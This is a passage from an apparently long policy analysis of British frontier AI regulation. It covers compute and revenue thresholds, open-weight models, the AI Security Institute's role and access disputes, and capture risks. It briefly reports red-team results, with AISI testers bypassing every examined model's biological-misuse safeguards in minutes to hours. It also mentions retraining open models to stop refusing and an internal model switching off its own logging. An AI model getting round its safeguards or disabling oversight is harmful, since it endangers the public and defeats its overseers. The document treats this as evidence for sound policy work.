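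| | AI clause in the cyber bill | Narrow frontier AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers whose models matter to an essential service | Frontier developers, whoever their customers are |
| Risks covered | Cyber incidents and loss of control that threaten essential services | Severe risks to public safety, including biological weapons |
| Testing | Government may inspect and test, or order a developer to test | Developers test every frontier model before release and share the results |
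| Risk thresholds | None announced | Developers must set and follow them, or the state sets them |
| Incident reports | Regulated organisations report within 24 and 72 hours; near misses undecided | Developers report incidents involving their own models |
| Penalties | Sanctions for refusing to comply | Fines, loss of government contracts or a delay to release |
| Left to secondary legislation | Most of the detail | Thresholds and testing methods |

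The clause is in one respect stronger than the bill the Tony Blair Institute proposed in 2024, which relied on developers to test their own models. Under the clause, the government could do the testing itself, but it would not have to. A narrow bill would require tests of every frontier model before release, whereas ministers could leave their new power unused for years, especially if they thought using it might upset the companies.

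The gap is widest on biological weapons. The clause is about protecting computer systems such as those of a hospital or a power station, and a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen might have no connection to them. The same is true of a consumer chatbot with millions of British users, unless an essential service relies on it.

Smith's account of the clause doesn't mention a power to stop a release or shut down a model. MPs had suggested one earlier in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, under which regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the government's own late amendments include powers to keep risky technology suppliers out of critical infrastructure. If these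 powers applied to an AI developer, ministers could remove its model from the electricity grid, but everyone else in Britain could keep using it.

### Too wide and too narrow

Smith objects mainly to how much discretion the clause would give ministers and how little time Parliament had to consider it. The government introduced it at the last stage for substantive changes in the Lords, and she expected a single Monday in October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. MPs debated it on 24 November, but at that stage they consider only the changes made by the Lords and don't go through the text line by line in committee.

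She has a good case on the process. A power to inspect foreign companies and test their products is significant enough for its own bill, but ministers added it to a bill about something else eleven months after introducing that bill. Parliament is also approving the power before seeing most of the rules, which is the kind of "skeleton" legislation that a Lords committee criticises. The government can reply that the summer's incidents were new, that a separate bill could have taken another year or more, and that it has promised to consult before writing the detail.

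Other critics think the protection doesn't go far enough. In November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded that the whole bill falls short of the security standards the country needs. It urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and make sure that regulators had the resources to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The peers were thinking mainly of attacks from Russia, China and Iran, but their point about scope applies equally to AI. Woollacott (2026) had already asked in October, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, whether Narayan's pledges went far enough.

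The clause can be too wide because it gives ministers a great deal of freedom in what they ask of a developer in scope. It can also be too narrow because whether a developer is in scope depends on who its customers are, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its models might be. A narrow bill with a clear definition of a frontier developer and a short list of duties would address both problems better, but it would need parliamentary time, which ministers have avoided giving since 2024.

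Reynolds's argument also counts against his own government's amendment. If a legal duty to submit to testing could drive American companies out of Britain, so could a power to inspect them wherever they are and punish them for refusing. A worried developer could easily avoid the clause by no longer supplying hospitals and power companies, the customers that most need good defences. Ministers might answer that companies expect security rules when they sell to a hospital, and that few would give up such customers over an occasional inspection. That is probably true, but supporters of a narrow bill make much the same argument for it.

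## Which models and developers the law would cover

Labour's manifesto promised to regulate a "handful of companies". Most people in the field could name them, but a court needs a test that it can also apply to new companies, and no minister has published one. In 2024, the Tony Blair Institute called "frontier AI" a poorly defined term and urged ministers to define it carefully in the bill. A good definition would cover future dangerous models without covering university laboratories.

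### Six possible tests

To decide which models a law covers, lawmakers most often use training compute, the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, and for years more compute was the main way to get a more capable model. But compute does not measure what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore treats it as an inexpensive initial filter for picking out the models that officials should examine properly.

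A training cost threshold is much the same test as a compute threshold, but measured in money. As chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold would cover smaller and smaller companies, while a fixed cost threshold would exempt larger and larger models.

A law can also base its scope on a company's revenue or its spending on AI research. Dean Ball, an American policy writer who has since worked in the White House and at OpenAI, gave a reason for preferring this approach in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post on his site Hyperdimensional. He argued that developers will always try to use less compute because it is a cost, but companies rarely try to get smaller.

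Measured capability is the criterion closest to the danger. A law could, for example, cover any model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Abilities are also hardest to measure during training, when some of the dangers would first appear.

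A threshold based on the number of users would cover models whose faults would spread widely, but it would miss a model that three people are using to design a virus. A minister or official could also designate a model or company by name. This can catch cases that every formula misses, but the official has to know about the model first, and the company may lobby against the decision or challenge it in court.

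### The lines other governments have drawn

The EU AI Act combines several of these tests. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and the number of users is one of the criteria. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all.

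The 10^25 figure dates from 2023. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, and the official text of 27 July still used 10^25. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

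California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. JD Supra notes that a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties. Affiliates' revenue is included, so a rich parent company can't avoid the extra duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing. Legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million and raised it to meet opponents' objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

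New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced this cost test with California's revenue test. Illinois passed a frontier AI law in July, the third by an American state according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

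| | Line for models | Line for developers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | In force, with enforcement powers since 2 August |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue for the extra duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue for the extra duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

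Congress could still override the state laws. A draft federal bill would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws.

### One model, counted several ways

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

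compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns during training, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the "active" parameters.

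Take a model with 200 billion active parameters (2 × 10^11) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13):

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than twice the EU threshold and about a quarter of the American one. EU law would presume that the model posed a systemic risk, but California law would not class it as a frontier model.

Now the developer trains the model further, rewarding it each time it finds a real software flaw. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that such training made up 10 to 20% of a model's total compute in 2025, and expected the share to grow. At 20%, the total rises to 3 × 10^25. The model's legal position hasn't changed anywhere, although it may have gone from mediocre to very good at hacking. If it had started at 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, the same share of further training would have taken it over.

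Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, changes the result much more. Suppose the small model has 20 billion active parameters and learns from 5 trillion tokens, all written by the large one. Training it takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and writing the tokens takes about another 2 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. The recitals of the EU Act count generating such synthetic data as part of training, which brings the total to 2.6 × 10^24, only about a quarter of the EU line. If the law also counted the compute that trained the large model, the total for the same small model would be about 2.7 × 10^25, well over the line.

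Computation done while a model is in use doesn't count as training, however much there is. The original model needs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, so a thousand-token answer takes 4 × 10^14. If a user lets it reason for a million tokens first, it uses about a thousand times as much computation and may solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training compute is still 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A user could also have hundreds of small models work together on one task, and each would still be below the threshold.

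A cost test has trouble with the same cases. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the original model costs about $33 million to train and a 10^26 model about $140 million. If the rent halves, the larger model costs $70 million, and a company that had trained nothing else would fall below New York's original $100 million threshold. New York foresaw the problem with distillation and set a separate $5 million threshold for it, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes. The small model would cost about $3.6 million, which is below that threshold too.

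### The same cases under a test of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start from the company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous year, or plans to spend it this year, on developing AI with broad, human-like abilities. If the developer in the example spends $2 billion a year, none of the engineering matters:

| Case | Training compute | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? | Developer over $1 billion? |
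|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| After further training | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Original model, reasoning for much longer | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small distilled model | 2.6 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| The same small model, made by a start-up | 2.6 × 10^24 | No | No | No |

In 2025 they counted five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States, close to the manifesto's "handful". Defining the law's scope by company rather than by model also makes it easier to cover dangers that have little to do with any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a spy who steals a new training method. And nobody has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company can report regularly on everything it is developing.

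A company might try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan aren't very worried about this, because banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. They are more worried about the start-up in the last row, because a test of company size will miss most small firms if dangerous abilities spread to many of them. They admit they have no very good answer to this problem.

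SB 53 uses revenue only to sort developers that have already passed its compute threshold. If the 2.4 × 10^25 model were its developer's largest, SB 53 wouldn't apply to that developer, however rich it was. Revenue is also a worse measure than spending for this purpose, because a laboratory with billions from investors could train an enormous model before it had sold anything, and SB 53 would class it among the smaller frontier developers.

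### How many models each line would catch

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In one 2025 forecast, between 103 and 306 models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 exceed 10^26. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of the same "scope creep" under SB 53, although that law's revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties.

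A moving threshold would avoid this. Ritchie and colleagues suggested covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and the 2025 forecast found that such a threshold would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But companies don't usually publish their training compute, so a developer could not tell whether it was covered without knowing its competitors' unpublished figures. A regulator would have to collect those figures in confidence and announce the threshold.

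The number of models above a compute threshold matters less if the threshold has little to do with danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no research ever found models above 10^26 especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and that the number was a rough way to cover the models that came after GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. The small models were almost certainly below 10^26.

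More efficient algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less reliable over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in four years. A fixed threshold would then miss an efficient new model while still covering an inefficient old one.

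This evidence is mostly about mathematics and programming, so it bears more directly on cyberattacks than on biological weapons, where a small model's patchier knowledge may hold it back. Compute is still a decent filter, since the companies that train the most capable models also tend to have the most chips, but it shouldn't be the only test for coverage. A British bill could cover any developer that either spends more than a set sum or trains a model above a set amount of compute, and let ministers designate the rare exception on advice from AISI. Capability tests could then decide how strict a covered company's duties should be. Since the company would have to run the tests and would be covered whatever they found, it would have much less to gain by avoiding evidence of what its models can do.

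California hasn't settled which companies to cover either. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, lists this among the decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### Open-weight models

The EU exempts providers of open-source models from some duties if the model is free and they publish its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that models with systemic risk don't get this exemption. So a developer that gives away a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP still has these duties.

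The exact position of the compute threshold matters more for open-weight models than for others, because anyone who has downloaded one can train it further. A model that was below the threshold on release may be much more capable a year later, and the developer can no longer withdraw it. The Tony Blair Institute expected open release to become more of a problem as models grew more capable and training got cheaper. A fixed compute threshold would also miss the most models under those conditions.

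Parliament could set a lower threshold for open-weight models. That would cover some of the university groups and small companies that can't afford the testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* suggests offering open-source developers free evaluations, which would remove much of the cost.

A safety rule should depend on whether people can download a model's parameters, not on the model's licence. The Tony Blair Institute suggested borrowing a definition of "open source" from the Open Source Initiative, a body that sets standards for software licences. That definition would suit an exemption meant to encourage research, but a safety rule based on it would miss several well-known downloadable models because their licences are too restrictive to qualify, even though a restrictive licence doesn't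 make a dangerous model safer.

### Models that never leave the company

The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A British bill that copied this definition could fail to cover a model that engineers use to build its successor, even if that model switches off its own logging. A test based on the number of users could miss it too, because its only users might be a few hundred staff.

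SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to explain how they review a model's risks before they release it or put it to "extensive" internal use, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The word "extensive" is the weak point. Fifty engineers trying out a model for a week probably wouldn't count, but one engineer could leave a thousand copies running unattended for as long, which seems much riskier. A bill could instead list specific activities, such as giving a model access to the company's own code, letting it run without supervision, or using it to train other models.

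A test of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI development, has a clear advantage when a company doesn't release its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to make money on the financial markets. The company has no customers for the model, but a test based on spending could still cover it.

### Firms that modify someone else's model

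Thousands of British firms adapt models that others have built, and a law that treated each of them as a frontier developer would be unworkable. In the EU, a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which hardly any customer would come near. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that if the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

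The rule protects ordinary businesses well. A software company that adapts the model for hospitals by training it on 100 million tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 200,000 of the original training. But somebody could use the same amount of compute to train an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The law would treat both modifications alike, because the rule is based on the amount of compute used, regardless of purpose.

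Lowering the fraction wouldn't help, because it would catch the hospital supplier long before it caught the saboteur. Parliament would do better to leave the fraction high and create a separate offence of knowingly removing safeguards against mass-casualty weapons. That offence would be hard to enforce, but it would target the saboteur.

Developers also modify their own models, sometimes every few weeks. SB 53 requires a new public report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, but large developers define in their own frameworks what counts as substantial. A series of updates could therefore make a model much better at hacking without any single update being big enough to report.

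### Who can move the line

Even people who want Parliament to settle the main policy tend to accept that a threshold like 10^26 will need changing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on California's plans, warns that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete as training gets more efficient and distillation spreads.

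The EU delegates updates to the Commission, while California leaves them to its legislature. The Act requires the Commission to change the EU's figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission hasn't changed it since 2023, although delegation was supposed to be the quicker method. California's legislators removed a power for the state's attorney general to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will review the definitions every year and advise the legislature, starting by January 2027, according to BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*.

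Ministers could also misuse a power to change the threshold. A minister under pressure from Washington could raise it until the law covered nobody. As a safeguard, the Act could set the first figures itself, so that the law worked from its first day, and let ministers change them only after publishing AISI's advice and winning a vote in both Houses. If ministers also had to publish a review every year, they couldn't keep an outdated figure simply by doing nothing.

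## Should the AI Security Institute advise or enforce

Under a frontier AI law, someone would have to test the covered developers' models and act on the results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) already tests models, but nobody has to act on its findings. Peter Kyle promised in November 2024 to make AISI an arm's-length body, but two years later it is still a team inside a government department. Supporters of a frontier AI law disagree about whether AISI should become the regulator.

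### AISI's status, money and record

In law, AISI is simply part of the Cabinet Office. Burnham moved it there in July 2026 without needing Parliament's consent. At the end of November, the AISI web page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, still placed the institute in the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham had abolished four months earlier.

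AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. The Tony Blair Institute put AISI's funding at £400 million until the end of the decade, or roughly £67 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), nearly two years' funding at the earlier rate. Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to publish how much funding it receives and how it divides the money, so that ministers could weigh its needs against those of other bodies, such as regulators.

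AISI has more than a hundred technical specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with recruiting top technical people to government for less than companies would pay them, and warn it against giving them too much to do. A regulator also needs lawyers, inspectors and people to handle appeals. If AISI had to enforce the law with its existing staff, it would do less testing.

By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models. In its Frontier AI Trends Report that December, it said its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, although doing so was getting harder. They needed about ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

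These results show that AISI is good at finding faults, but not how often developers delayed or changed a model because of what it found. Parliament would most need to know that to judge whether advice is enough. In 2024 MPs were already interested in whether AISI had requested changes to make models safer, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

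### Four designs

To see how the designs differ, suppose that three days before a release, AISI's testers get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The developer thinks the attack is too difficult to matter and wants to release the model anyway.

If AISI stays inside government, it can warn the developer and brief ministers, who can ring the chief executive, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. Ministers could also stop AISI from publishing its findings, since its staff work for them.

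The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to be a statutory arm's-length body that would advise ministers, regulators and the public but have no enforcement powers. AISI could then report publicly that a developer had broken its commitments, but ministers or, later, a regulator would decide any penalty. AISI would also have a mandate to share information with sector regulators while respecting trade secrets, so the medicines regulator, for example, could learn about a fault even if the public never saw the details.

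ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes making AISI the regulator. A company would need a licence to train any model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to present a plan for managing the risks, including how to shut the system down. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would also need a licence, but would get it automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown, so AISI could stop the release in this case without asking anyone else.

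Finally, Parliament could set up a separate regulator and leave AISI to supply the evidence, as Ritchie and colleagues proposed in 2025. The regulator would read AISI's report, hear the developer's answer and decide. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a new regulator, but with a far wider remit. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes it as a body "with teeth" for the whole supply chain. It would have to deal with recruitment software as well as pathogens.

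The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants statutory access to models and a power to stop them. It also says the voluntary cooperation behind AISI's work "must be protected and strengthened". The easiest way to get both is probably for AISI to keep working with the companies while another body issues the orders.

The table assumes the usual British practice on appointments, in which ministers choose the heads of public bodies after an open competition.

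| Design | Who appoints the head | Who can demand a model | Who publishes findings | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI stays inside government | Ministers and senior officials | Nobody, beyond the AI clause in the cyber bill | AISI, if its department agrees | Nobody, beyond the AI clause in the cyber bill |
| Statutory technical body | Ministers, on terms set by the Act | Nobody, unless the Act adds a power | AISI, in its own right | Ministers at first, then a regulator |
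| AISI as regulator | Ministers, on terms set by the Act | AISI, as a condition of the licence | AISI | AISI |
| Separate regulator | Ministers appoint both heads | The regulator, with AISI testing for it | AISI on the science, the regulator on its decisions | The regulator |

### What independence from ministers would change

If an Act put AISI on a statutory footing, it would be much harder to close, because a prime minister would have to persuade Parliament to repeal or amend the Act. The Act could also protect AISI's head from dismissal over an unwelcome report and let AISI publish without permission. These protections would matter most when the government was courting the company being assessed. For example, a minister negotiating with a developer over a new data centre has an obvious reason to withhold a report that the developer's latest model is unsafe.

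Even if AISI were independent, ministers would still set its budget and could leave it badly underfunded without amending the Act. They would normally choose its head as well.

The Tony Blair Institute suggested basing AISI on the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' health data. The Guardian has statutory independence from the health department and produces guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. But the health secretary appoints the Guardian, and health bodies only have to "have regard" to the guidance. A similar AISI could tell developers how to test a model properly, but they could reject its advice after considering it.

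The paper's cautionary example is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government set up in 2018 to advise on data and AI. It was supposed to become independent but never did. Ministers later renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and the Tony Blair Institute thinks its effectiveness suffered. AISI's history looks uncomfortably similar so far, with a new name, a new department and an unkept promise of independence. But AISI is in a stronger position because foreign governments and AI companies value its work, so ministers would lose more by neglecting it.

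Independence might even make it harder for AISI to keep its access to American models. When it lost that access in the autumn, Narayan spent weeks negotiating with the companies and the US government to get it back. A body at arm's length from ministers could still ask for such help, but it would be further from the people who can call the White House.

### Whether enforcement would destroy trust

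The Tony Blair Institute argued that companies work with AISI because they respect it as a technical body, and that making it a regulator would undermine their trust. This is plausible, because an engineer who tells an AISI tester about a weakness gets help fixing it. If AISI could fine the company, the engineer would probably talk to a lawyer first, and AISI would hear about the weakness weeks later and in more guarded terms. The AI company staff who contributed to the paper prefer a tester that can't punish them, but they also know best how their own engineers would react.

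The paper compared AISI to the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does similar work in the United States. Both are respected technical bodies that don't regulate. The comparison is loose, because a manufacturer takes an instrument to the National Physical Laboratory to get a calibration certificate it wants, whereas an AI developer may well prefer that nobody examine its model too closely.

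NIST is also a less suitable example than the paper suggests, because it has some legal powers. Since 2002 American law has let it investigate serious building failures, enter the site and subpoena evidence, although it can't punish anyone or assign blame. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch works much the same way. Its inspectors can demand wreckage, records and interviews, but they investigate to prevent future accidents and leave prosecutions to others. Airlines still cooperate with them despite these powers.

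A technical body can have the right to see evidence without becoming a regulator, and most of the worry about trust is about punishment. Parliament could give AISI the right to examine the models a law covers, but no power to fine anyone. This wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because developers would have more reason to be guarded than witnesses in an air accident investigation. Air accident investigators arrive after the crash, and the law limits how anyone else can use what witnesses tell them. AISI would often test models before release, and its evidence might go straight to a regulator that could block the launch.

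### The case for making AISI the regulator

ControlAI argues that Britain urgently needs binding rules to manage the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. If the danger is that large, managing it matters much more than avoiding some loss of goodwill between testers and companies.

There is also a practical argument for letting AISI enforce. In the case of the biological safeguards, AISI has three days, and its staff already understand the attack and could act at once. A separate regulator would have to rely on AISI's judgement or hire its own experts. Very few people can do this work, and government already struggles to match what companies pay for one such team. The Tony Blair Institute estimates that a new regulator would also take several years to set up, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

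ControlAI's own version would give AISI far too much to do, however. As well as developers, it would have to license every cloud provider and data centre with more than 10^17 FLOP per second of computing power. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 250 chips reach that line. A data centre of that size would need more than three years to train one model at ControlAI's own threshold of 10^25 FLOP:

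10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

AISI would therefore have to check the paperwork of many data centres that could not train a frontier model in any useful time. It would also have to enforce bans on particular capabilities in smaller models that needed no training licence. ControlAI could fix much of this by raising the computing threshold. Licensing only the few frontier developers would be a more realistic job for AISI, but the institute would still face the problem of trust.

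### What has happened to AISI's access so far

Officials reportedly fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates any new regulator. That would be a serious loss, because AISI could then test models only after they were released, too late for developers to fix faults before the public used them.

Companies have withheld models from AISI before, when Britain had neither a regulator nor a bill. According to Wired-Gov, the MPs who discovered this in May 2024 regarded it as a breach of the Bletchley Park agreement and wanted the next government to name the companies and publish their reasons for refusing. Gilbert + Tobin report that the MPs also worried that AISI might have trouble getting access in future without the power to compel it.

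Access then improved a great deal without any such powers. In April 2024, AISI signed a cooperation agreement with its American counterpart, which the US government had set up inside NIST. By the end of that year the two institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. By July 2026, according to Narayan, AISI had evaluated all the main recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Officials have good reason to think that cooperation works and is worth protecting.

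But 2026 also showed how little protection it has:

- **June:** The US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect banned foreign users from both. Two weeks later it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some trusted partners, as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports.
- **8 July:** Liam Byrne told ministers at the Business and Trade Committee that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models in recent weeks.
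- **1 September:** Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. It left AISI out of testing before release for the first time, though similar American organisations got access, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.
- **22 September:** Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had tested them, as Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, explains.
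- **11 October:** The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the first press report of the White House's request and the news of its reversal. The interruption lasted nearly six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

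A senior American official explained the September request by saying "they're American companies", and the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models, according to Stan. No British law provoked any of this. Some officials oppose a regulator in order to protect AISI's access, but the current arrangement failed to protect it.

But the same events give them a better argument. If the White House can cut AISI off with a request to two companies, it could do so again in retaliation for a British fine. The likelihood of that would depend on the duty being enforced. The Straits Times reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but that his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Washington could hardly object to a British reporting duty that resembled its own. It would probably object much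 more strongly to a British regulator that tried to block the release of an American model.

### Whether companies accept compulsion elsewhere

AI companies have tolerated legal duties elsewhere. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out a way to comply with the EU AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act still applies to both.

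This is decent evidence that disclosure rules don't drive companies out of a large market. It is weaker evidence about rules on testing access, because a developer can publish everything California requires without giving the state access to an unreleased model.

The record on early testing so far favours the officials. If Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access in July, as Narayan told MPs, the EU had failed to get it despite a much bigger market and a binding law. But the European Commission could not use its powers to inspect models until 2 August, after he spoke, so the comparison was hardly fair. The case for relying on goodwill will be much weaker if the companies start showing the Commission their models early, but the officials will have been right if the companies give it only what the law requires and keep giving AISI more.

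Parliament can act before that question is answered. A reserve power to demand models from companies that are free to cooperate but choose not to seems worth having, given how quickly AISI lost access in September. A separate regulator should probably hold the power to fine companies or block releases, because the argument about trust is strongest for those powers and the regulator could still use AISI's evidence. The drawback is that decisions would be slower when a release is three days away.

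### Keeping the industry from capturing its tester

Regulatory capture is when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. In February 2024, the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* told ministers to guard against it with stronger governance and transparency measures, including at AISI. The peers saw open and closed model developers each lobbying for rules that would suit them. According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, they were also concerned about "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink".

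AISI could be captured inadvertently by the companies whose models it tests. Many of its staff came from the leading AI companies and could return for much higher pay. They may share those companies' views about which dangers matter, even if nobody has lobbied them. AISI also needs each company's goodwill to get access to its next model, which gives it a reason to soften its report on the current one. A legal right to examine models would reduce that pressure, so the risk of capture counts against leaving AISI as it is.

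Funding also makes the government dependent on AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The government is putting in £100 million, so the two companies could supply two-thirds of the total. The lab is separate from AISI, but ministers would be relying on OpenAI and Anthropic to support it when they might one day have to penalise them.

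The Tony Blair Institute suggested exploring industry contributions to the cost of safety testing, which it called standard practice in many regulated sectors. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, is funded by fees from the firms it regulates. A compulsory fee is much safer than a voluntary contribution, because a company that dislikes a test result can't stop paying.

AISI could also get too close to the firms that check AI systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, which they say has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. AISI would help set the standards for firms that test models used in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. Leaving certification to another body is sensible, but if AISI also became the regulator, it would have to judge the work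 of an industry it was helping to promote. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the commission up in 1974.

An Act could deal with some of this by requiring AISI to publish the terms of its access to each model, including how long its testers had and what the developer asked it to leave out of the report. It could also ban staff from owning shares in the companies they test and make them wait before joining one. Many of the engineers AISI most wants to hire expect to return to the industry. They might accept a six-month wait, but two years would probably deter a lot of them.

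## Can British law bind AI companies abroad

Most of the companies that a frontier AI law would cover build their models in the United States or China. Parliament can still legislate for them, because it can expressly apply an Act to conduct anywhere in the world, which lawyers call extraterritorial reach. Making a foreign company obey is much harder, since British bailiffs can't seize money from a bank account in California and an American court may refuse to help.

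### What ties a foreign developer to Britain

The Act would need some link between the developer and Britain, and the choice of link largely decides which penalties will work.

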